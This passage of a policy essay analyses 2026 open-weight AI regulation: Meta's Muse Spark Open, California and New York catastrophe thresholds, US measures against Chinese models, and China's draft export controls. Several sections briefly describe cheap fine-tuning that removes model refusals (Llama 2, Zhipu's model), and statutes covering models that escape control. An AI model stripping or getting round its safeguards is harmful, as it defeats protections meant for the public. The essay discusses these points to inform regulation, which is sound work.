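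When Meta released the next version in July, it could not rule out high risk in cybersecurity before safeguards either, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). On 15 October, less than six months after the April report, Meta published the weights of a model called Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as version 1.2.

Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it had given the model extra safety training because of the particular risks of open weights, and that the model met the thresholds Meta's framework requires for release. In the same announcement, Meta invited developers to tune the model further and explained how to run it on two desktop computers. Extra safety training is reassuring only if it survives that kind of tuning, and the refusals of Llama 2 and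 gpt-oss did not. Meta did not say in the announcement whether it had tried to remove the refusals from Muse Spark Open.

Wang's phrase "in its current form" had left room for a later release, and the new version may have been safer. Meta also had other reasons to publish. Chavez, who helped compile an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, found that Llama was used in 14 of the 36 disclosed cases where a project built on an existing open model. If Meta stopped publishing its best work, many of those governments would have to look for models elsewhere.

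*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary. Holding back the strongest model limits misuse, but it also keeps competitors from using Meta's best work for free, so the choice alone does not show how much Meta feared a biological attack.

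## US state laws that define catastrophe by a number of deaths, 2024–2026

OpenAI and Meta each set their own threshold for severe harm. California lawmakers tried to set one by statute. Their first attempt, SB 1047, passed the legislature in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A milder bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, that December and rewrote it three months later.

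### The definitions and the duties

All of these bills and laws apply only to the largest models, generally those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act also covered a model only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million, while SB 53 puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "critical harm" partly as "mass casualties" but did not specify how many. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) initially set New York's threshold at 100 people, but the amended text from the New York State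 Senate (2026) copies California's definition.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act as signed (2025) | RAISE Act as amended (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | "Mass casualties", no number | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Dollar figure | $500 million, except for weapons | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
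| Routes to harm | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model under limited human oversight; other harms of similar gravity | Expert-level help with the same weapons; cyberattacks or certain crimes by a model with no meaningful human oversight; a model escaping control | The same weapons; crimes by a model with no meaningful human intervention | Same as SB 53 |
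| Main duties | Safety plan, testing, yearly audit, ability to shut the model down; no release at unreasonable risk | Published safety framework and model report; incident reports within 15 days | Published safety plan; incident reports within 72 hours; no release at unreasonable risk | Same as SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours; registration and a fee |
| Open weights | No exemption; duties extend to many copies | No exemption; developer may release once it publishes its report | No exemption; the ban on risky releases applies | No exemption; developer may release after registering and reporting |
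| Largest civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | Never | 1 January 2026 | Replaced in March 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 requires that harm both reach one of the numerical thresholds and occur by one of the listed routes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the thresholds and routes as if either were enough. If criminals use an open model to plan a cyberattack and carry it out themselves, SB 53's definition probably does not cover the result, however many people die, because humans supervised the attack. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave "precise instructions" for such an attack.

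The definitions also contain a version of the marginal-risk test. SB 53 excludes information that is already public in much the same form, but only if the source isn't a foundation model (the law's term for a general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's open model gives the same one. This is stricter than OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models, and it prevents a series of small releases from raising the baseline. SB 1047 was looser and would have let a developer cite any public source except another very large model or a copy of one.

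### Why SB 1047's threshold did not reassure open-source developers

Supporters of SB 1047 cited its high thresholds in response to people who feared for open source. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, told anyone spending less than $100 million on computing that the bill "does not apply to you, at all", apart from some protections for whistleblowers. Even large developers would have had to plan only for mass casualties or damage in the hundreds of millions of dollars, not for harms such as spam.

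But few open-source developers train models at that cost, so the cost threshold spared most of them the paperwork. Many build on weights that a large company has published, and the law could still hurt them by leading the company to keep its next model closed.

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version of the bill provided for a "positive safety determination", for which a developer had to "reasonably exclude" the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. The developer had to account for changes that other people might make after training, which is very demanding for open weights because the developer does not know who will modify the model or how.

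The final bill still barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a "covered model derivative" would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Derivatives included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. Anyone who spent more than $10 million on further training, and used enough computing power, became the developer of a new model and took on the duties for it.

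Below that level, the definition was unclear. Read literally, it covered a fine-tuned copy only if the tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would exclude the $200 fine-tuning that removed Llama 2's refusals. But the original developer still had to test for the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. A court might also have decided that the original model had "materially enabled" any harm the cheap copy caused.

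The shutdown duty caused alarm because developers cannot shut down a model on someone else's computer. Lawmakers responded by limiting the duty to training and to copies "controlled by" the developer. But companies that ran large computing clusters still had to be able to cut off any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, even if that customer was running its own copy of an open model.

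It was harder to settle what a developer should have foreseen. SB 1047 required "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law, and listed factors a court could consider, including the rigour of the developer's risk assessment and how its safety plan compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. If most of those companies kept their models closed and monitored their users, an open-weight developer's plan might look inferior however carefully the developer had tested the weights.

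The first RAISE Act dealt with this more directly. A developer was responsible for harm someone did with its model only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence", and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. This would have protected open developers from blame for many unlikely crimes. It might also have excluded the pandemic that Greenblatt feared, because a court could easily find that an event with an added yearly chance of about 0.1% was not a probable consequence.

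### The amendments and the veto

California's lawmakers made several other changes before they passed SB 1047. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed eliminating the "limited duty exemption", which had developed from the early safety determination, so developers no longer had to rule out hazardous capabilities to qualify for lighter requirements. The final bill also reserved one of the nine seats on a new oversight board for a member of the open-source community.

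Supporters thought the bill now required little more than ordinary prudence. thezvi wrote that nobody had to "prove" anything or prevent every harm. The attorney general could seek the main fines only if a violation had hurt someone, caused property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A company could still have published model weights after careful testing, perhaps like the testing OpenAI later did on gpt-oss.

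These are decent replies to the claim that the bill banned open models, but an open developer would still have carried more legal risk than a closed one, because it could have faced claims over copies it could not recall. The attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction, which might have barred a developer from publishing weights.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether people used a model in high-risk settings. He did not argue that the mass-casualty threshold was too low.

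### How New York's ban became a disclosure law

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models. SB 53 does not ban risky releases, and it does not require audits or the ability to shut models down.

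The framework can still restrict a release indirectly, because a company breaks state law if it promises to withhold models above some level of danger and then publishes one. Greenblatt wanted critics to hold companies to their own safety policies, and SB 53 lets the attorney general enforce those policies in court. But a company can write a permissive policy, and a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

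New York's first version was tougher and banned any deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had threatened to replace the bill with California's text or veto it. She complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

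The amendments removed the ban, cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, and lowered the casualty threshold from 100 to 50. Andrew Gounardes, the bill's sponsor in the state senate, had defended the original as a basic safeguard, asking in a statement whether parents would let a child ride in a car without a seatbelt or airbags (Gounardes, 2025). The comparison fits a duty to make a safety plan quite well, but it fits open weights less well because anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards.

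From 2027, a large developer may not deploy a frontier model in New York under the amended Act without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. This is the Act's one feature that resembles licensing. The statement covers the company's identity, owners and contacts. Unlike the encryption rules that Bernstein challenged, the Act does not let officials refuse a release because they consider it dangerous.

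Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind on 6 July 2026. The law requires yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties on frameworks and audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm thinks the three states have effectively created a national standard, because developers will offer their models everywhere.

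President Trump signed an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress could still override one. In June 2026 two members of the House released a bipartisan draft bill that would stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks during that period.

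A Senate draft from September went further and would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Neither draft had become law by early December 2026, so SB 53 was still in force and the New York and Illinois laws were due to take effect in January.

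### Fifty casualties and a pandemic

Covid killed roughly 20 million people by the estimate that Soice and colleagues used, about 400,000 times SB 53's threshold. An epidemic the size of the one in Righetti's model would kill 2.5 million people, 50,000 times the threshold. Gopal and colleagues suggested a fraction of covid's toll as the trigger for their insurance scheme, and even a thousandth of that toll would be 20,000 deaths.

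Serious injuries count too, so an incident could qualify even if nobody died. The Tokyo sarin attack injured far more people than it killed, and might well have passed 50 deaths and serious injuries combined. The anthrax letters of 2001, which left 22 people dead or ill, would not have met the casualty threshold. California and New York therefore regulate open models for harms smaller than a pandemic, though most ordinary misuse would not reach their thresholds.

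The statutes also require the risk to be "foreseeable and material", but they give no minimum probability. A company and the attorney general could disagree by a factor of a thousand about how probable a risk must be to count as material.

### A billion dollars and no deaths

Under SB 53, an incident can also count as a catastrophe without hurting anyone. If an AI agent with no meaningful human supervision tricked a bank into transferring $1.1 billion to the wrong account, the incident would qualify because the law counts theft by false pretence and treats intangible assets as property. A fall in a company's share price would not count because the law excludes lost equity.

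At the roughly $8 million per death that Righetti used, SB 53's $1 billion threshold equals about 125 deaths, and its 50-death threshold equals $400 million. The law therefore requires more harm when the loss is financial, but the two thresholds are of similar size. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is a hundred times higher.

SB 53's $1 billion threshold counts against the strict claim that only mass death can matter, but the law's definition still doesn't cover the smaller harms, piracy and money laundering, for which courts and officials restricted DVD-copying code and Tornado Cash. People carried out those acts, and SB 53 counts financial crimes only when a model commits them with no meaningful human oversight or while evading control. A gang that used an open model to steal $2 billion from pensioners through separate phone calls would probably fall outside the definition, because people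 directed the thefts and no single incident caused $1 billion in losses.

### Lower thresholds for lighter burdens

A supporter of the pandemic threshold could consistently accept SB 53, because the law does not stop anyone from publishing a model. This suggests that the harm needed to justify a rule should rise with the burden it puts on openness.

Suppose, for illustration, that disclosure duties cost the industry $25 million a year and a ban on powerful open models would cost society $16 billion a year. Valuing each death prevented at $8 million, disclosure is worth its cost if it prevents one incident with 50 deaths every 16 years. The ban would have to prevent 40 such incidents a year, or lower the yearly chance of a covid-sized pandemic by 0.01 percentage points. Greenblatt's estimate of the added risk is more than ten times that, so by his figures even the ban would be worth its cost,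 before counting any safety research it prevented. Someone who thinks the risk is a hundred times smaller than he does should oppose the ban but could still support disclosure.

SB 53 to some extent reserves heavier requirements for greater harm. A developer must report an incident in which it loses control of a model and one person is hurt, but it has to write safety plans only for risks to more than 50 people. The casualty threshold also fell as the requirements became lighter. An earlier draft of SB 53, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, set the threshold at more than 100 people and required audits from 2030. The final law lowered the threshold to more than 50 and removed the audits. New York lowered its threshold from 100 to 50 when it gave up its ban.

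This may be a coincidence. New York took its whole definition, including the number, from California, and Hochul's complaint was about clarity. The dollar figures also run against the principle, since SB 1047 had the heaviest duties and the lowest figure, $500 million. Outside AI, a court order banned the program DeCSS outright over film piracy.

If small harms justify light duties, larger ones should justify heavier duties, but SB 53 treats a risk of 51 serious injuries much like a risk of 50 million deaths. The legislature wrote that safety would depend on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", yet the law's duties do not increase with those risks. A developer may publish its report at the same time as the model's weights, when it is too late for a warning to prevent the release. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls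 mandatory transparency the right starting point for technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is reasonable for most risks, but less so for irreversible ones.

A more serious objection from people who value openness is that burdens can grow once the casualty threshold is accepted. When three states have similar laws on catastrophic risk, legislators can add duties without reopening the argument about what counts as a catastrophe. Illinois has already added audits to a law that Davis Wright Tremaine describes as substantially harmonised with the other two. New York's regulator may consider further reporting requirements. If Congress gave the federal government the power to block models and borrowed California's definition, 50 serious injuries would become grounds for a ban, although California chose that figure for a law that requires paperwork.

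The evidence for this is mixed so far. California and New York both enacted lighter duties than their legislatures first passed, and Meta published Muse Spark Open nine months after SB 53 took effect. One release by a very rich company is weak evidence about smaller developers, but it shows that a large American company was still willing to publish weights. Legislators could also meet much of the objection by setting a separate threshold for each power, so that reaching the threshold for requiring a safety plan would not automatically allow a ban.

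## The dispute over Chinese open-weight models, 2026

The state laws let a large company publish a model's weights once it has written its safety plan and filed its reports. In July 2026 federal officials were reportedly considering harsher measures against open models from China. The immediate cause was Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released on 16 July. According to AKE Group's *China* (2026), K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several benchmarks, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also cost much less to use than the leading American models.

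Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of a model as capable as Moonshot's K3. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that Moonshot uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day early. After that, the US government could restrict what Americans did with K3 but could not withdraw it.

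### Measures that US officials considered

The discussion began before K3. On 8 July, Cooper (2026) reported (Engadget; *CNBC*) that the government wanted to restrict companies' use of Chinese AI, which many were adopting to cut costs. Axios reported on 20 July that officials were again weighing their options. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes these options as ways to make Chinese models harder for American companies to use without necessarily banning them.

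Several of the ideas dated from 2025. The Commerce Department had considered adding Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, which restricts dealings with foreign organisations. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes another proposal, an executive order that would let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Security agencies also considered issuing an advisory against using the models. Adding a laboratory to the Entity List might have less effect than expected, since the Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, was already on the list and anyone could still download its latest weights.

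Much of the argument was about competition. Chinese open models were cheap and good enough for many jobs, and China hawks feared that American companies would come to depend on them. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen model in its customer service agent.

Officials also accused Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China of taking American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could sanction companies found guilty of such copying. Like the film studios' complaint about DVD-copying code, this one concerns financial loss rather than deaths.

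Security was another reason, and it covered both spying and hacking. The measures under discussion would restrict business use of Chinese models. That helps if a model might leak an American company's data, but it doesn't stop a terrorist from downloading the weights to get help making a virus. Restricting business use is therefore a poor remedy for mass-casualty misuse, and it would be an odd choice if that were officials' main concern.

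### The industry letter of 24 July

More than 200 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that urged the government not to restrict open models. Anthropic did not sign. Its main rivals in closed models, Google and OpenAI, held back at first but signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

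The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. They argued that prohibition was the wrong response because attackers will use advanced AI, and defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. They also argued that open weights let many researchers look for flaws and develop safeguards. Closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't see, they argued, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

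The argument about defenders is strongest for software. If a model can find a flaw in a widely used program, the program's developers can use the same model to find and fix it. Whether this helps defenders more than attackers depends on how quickly the developers act. Suppose a new open model can find 100 flaws in a program, and developers fix 90 before anyone exploits them. Attackers can still use the other ten, which they might not have found without the model, but the program has 90 fewer flaws for later attackers to exploit.

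The argument about safeguards conflates developing them with keeping them in place. Researchers can use open weights to develop better safeguards, but they can't stop a malicious user from removing them. Fine-tuning that cost $200 removed Llama 2's refusals, and it would have worked just as well if many more researchers had helped design them.

The companies also wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This is sensible for fraud or ordinary hacking, where authorities can respond after observing some harm, but it would be a mistake to wait for a pandemic to happen. The phrase could also cover dangers demonstrated in laboratory tests, and the companies did support rigorous evaluation, though they did not mention biology.

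### Amodei's answer from biology

Dario Amodei replied in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July, the day Moonshot uploaded K3's weights. He agreed with much of the letter, including its claims that open weights expand access, help competition and give customers more control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

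He gave the example of biology, where he worried that capable models might let people "quickly weaponize pandemic-level viruses with widely available materials", while defence would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply covid vaccines. The example is a good argument against assuming that what works for software will work for everything.

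It does not show that current open models make such an attack likely. Amodei presented the asymmetry as a worry about sufficiently capable models and wanted pre-release testing to settle the question. Testing can settle only part of it, because a controlled trial can measure how much a model helps somebody make a virus, but not how quickly governments would detect an outbreak or distribute a vaccine.

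Amodei's main concern in the statement was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or deep repression of its own people. His second was misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks, together with problems in the models' own alignment. In January he had called biology the area that worried him most, so his priorities appear to have changed, unless he was then comparing only kinds of misuse. He said he had held both positions consistently for many years.

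He thought his main concern did not depend on whether a model was open, because the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services. He proposed keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and cracking down on industrial-scale distillation. Someone can therefore fear an AI catastrophe that does not involve biology and still not conclude that anyone should restrict open software.

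He rejected a ban on American companies using Chinese open models because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses." But he thought open weights could be riskier than closed models, and he proposed mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. He spoke well of industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

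### Whether mandatory testing would amount to a ban

A test that treats open and closed models alike could still stop most releases of capable open models. Suppose regulators allow a model only if it adds less than 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of a major biological attack. Two models would each add 0.05 points without safeguards. One is closed, and its safeguards stop 90% of the misuse, so it adds 0.005 points and passes. The other is open, so users can remove its safeguards, and it fails because it adds the full 0.05 points.

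As models improve, more of them will be dangerous enough without safeguards to fail in this way. Open developers would then always have to release less capable models than closed ones. A supporter of testing can answer that the rule restricts danger, not openness, and that regulators should not ignore a real difference between the two models. But a developer who can't publish the weights will not much care whether regulators meant to restrict danger or openness.

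Amodei replied that nobody should decide the result in advance. He pointed to research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training strategies that might make open models safer. OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss after its worst-case test also suggests that testing need not amount to a ban. But OpenAI chose its own standard for passing, and a government that compared the model only with the internet, not with rival open models, might have decided differently.

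American testing would also do little about Chinese models if their developers ignored it. Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global to work and that the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree. He thought limited cooperation on biological weapons was possible because China would benefit too. If he is wrong, American developers would have to follow the rule while attackers downloaded models from elsewhere. This seems a more serious problem for his proposal than the accusation that testing is a disguised ban.

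Axios reports that critics, including White House AI adviser David Sacks, also accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business. Amodei accepted that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal". His opposition to the ban counts in his favour, because a ban was the measure that would have helped Anthropic most directly against cheap Chinese models. But the measures he supported would also help Anthropic. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would slow its Chinese rivals, and strict testing would probably burden open developers more than closed ones.

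The signatories had interests of their own. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and cloud companies sell them computing time. DoorDash, which also signed, was under investigation by two House committees over its use of Chinese models. These interests have no bearing on whether biology favours attackers.

### The White House framework of August 2026

By the time officials were arguing about Chinese open models, the government had already restricted two closed American ones. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had breakthrough hacking abilities. President Trump responded with an executive order on 2 June that created a voluntary review of the most capable new models. According to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, companies could give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before they shared it with trusted partners.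 Officials would use classified benchmarks to decide which models the review covered. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers, as Khawam describes. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 in late June to a small group of partners. It received approval for a broad launch in July.

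The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps made the review voluntary in name only, since companies had seen what happened to Anthropic. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but warns that officials could use such power in secret to favour friends and punish enemies. It recommends that Congress require disclosure and access to the courts whenever a government restricts a model, including an open one.

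The administration completed its framework for these reviews in early August but did not publish it. Three people familiar with the policy said it dealt with cybersecurity risks and would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). Axios reported that, under the text, nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after release. The January 2025 export rule had treated open models in much the same way.

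The exemption is hard to justify by the severity of the harm. If an open and a closed model have the same hacking ability, the open one deserves at least as much scrutiny before release, because nobody can recall it afterwards. In September, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The report weakened one possible defence of the exemption, that open models did not yet match the best closed ones.

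Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, gave a practical reason for the exemption. He told Axios that a voluntary scheme "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", because it relied on companies that wanted to cooperate with the US government. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition. On either account, officials exempted open models for reasons other than a belief that they were harmless.

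### China's draft export controls

Beijing was considering its own restrictions. In July its commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the options went as far as barring public release. China had good reason to hesitate, because its support for open weights is, as the Jamestown Foundation describes it, a hedge against American restrictions on computing power. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers had been predicting a more closed Chinese system since January 2025, yet the open releases continued.

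On 16 October China proposed changes to its catalogue of controlled exports. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of 14 technologies and restrict 26 others. Twenty-three of the 40 involve AI. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent the misuse of systems that could threaten critical infrastructure and national security by writing and modifying malicious software on their own. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) adds that the draft would prohibit exports of AI for generating malicious code and restrict those of AI for finding vulnerabilities.

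The controls would leave a lot of room for open models. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. Exports of open-source technology would need only a simplified licence. But if a developer needs even a simple licence before first posting new weights, the government is treating publication as an export, as the State Department did with Bernstein's encryption code.

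In the same draft, Beijing also proposed to stop companies from transferring ownership of intellectual property in some new cell and gene therapies. The reason is commercial, since these medicines are valuable, and has little to do with the risk of someone making a virus.

CNAS thought the draft signalled a potential shift in China's long embrace of open weights. A Straits Times columnist read it as a sign that Beijing wanted people to know it could cut off the supply, though it was not doing so (*No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, 2026). Any such threat would apply mainly to future models. Companies that had downloaded Qwen or K3 could keep running their copies, though they might get no improved versions.

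### The restrictions that went furthest

By late November, the American restrictions on Chinese models that had progressed furthest were those on the government's own use. In October, the Department of Homeland Security barred the Chinese developer DeepSeek's technology from the computer systems of all federal civilian agencies. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the order and accused the Chinese Communist Party of using DeepSeek to spy, steal and get around controls on American chips.

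Bills in Congress would go further. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying restricted Chinese models or American software built on them, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. A section of the Senate's defence bill would keep models from ten named Chinese companies, and derivatives made by fine-tuning or distillation, out of the Defense Department. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, while the Senate's had passed only in committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

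Ordinary American companies remained free to use Chinese models. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report from 18 November, describes a plan to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. Officials hoped this would discourage its use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. In October, Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. It said others could now extract 90% to 99% less of its models' reasoning, which gave the government less reason to restrict open models over copying.

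| Measure | Status | Main harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Export directive on Anthropic's closed models | Issued in June 2026 | Hacking, judging by the events that led to it |
| Order against DeepSeek in federal civilian agencies | Issued in October 2026 | Spying and theft, according to Moolenaar |
| Senate defence bill's ban on Chinese models | Not law by mid-October | Chinese influence in military systems |
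| China FIREWALL Act | Introduced on 1 October | Chinese influence in federal systems |
| Sanctions or Entity List action over distillation | Considered, not adopted by mid-November | Copying of American models |
| Disclosure of Chinese models by US companies | Under discussion in November | Dependence on Chinese technology |
| China's export catalogue | Draft; consultation closed on 15 November | Malicious software and loss of sensitive technology |

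A person who thinks only mass death can justify restricting open software could accept most of the American measures. A government that refuses to install DeepSeek is choosing its own software, and everyone else can still download the model. Zhou expects the measures to reach further, because contractors that sell to the government may avoid Chinese models altogether. That is still far short of a ban on publishing weights, which the US government did not adopt. China's draft comes closer to restricting publication, and the ministry justified it by citing cyber misuse and national security.

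A severe cyberattack might pass California's 50-casualty threshold, but the examples in the American debate were usually milder. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and Moolenaar's committee described breaches at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The committees also warned that users could remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

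The committees mainly compared the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, Chinese companies whose cheap products American phone networks bought for years despite official warnings. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a company can run an open model on its own computers and keep using it if China withdraws support, but it may struggle to learn which of its suppliers' products contain one. The harm the committees had in mind was mostly expense and dependence. Their main recommendations were to build an American alternative, find out which models companies are running, share information about threats, punish illicit copying and work with allies.

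The risk of mass death therefore had little influence on the measures that governments adopted or nearly adopted. Biology mattered mainly in Amodei's reply to the letter, where he used it to argue for testing while opposing a ban. The officials who wanted to limit Chinese models cited concerns about copying, spying and dependence, which counts against the claim that advocates of restriction need biology because nothing else is frightening enough. But these officials were mostly different people from the biosecurity researchers of 2023, so their reasons are weak evidence about why those researchers chose biology.
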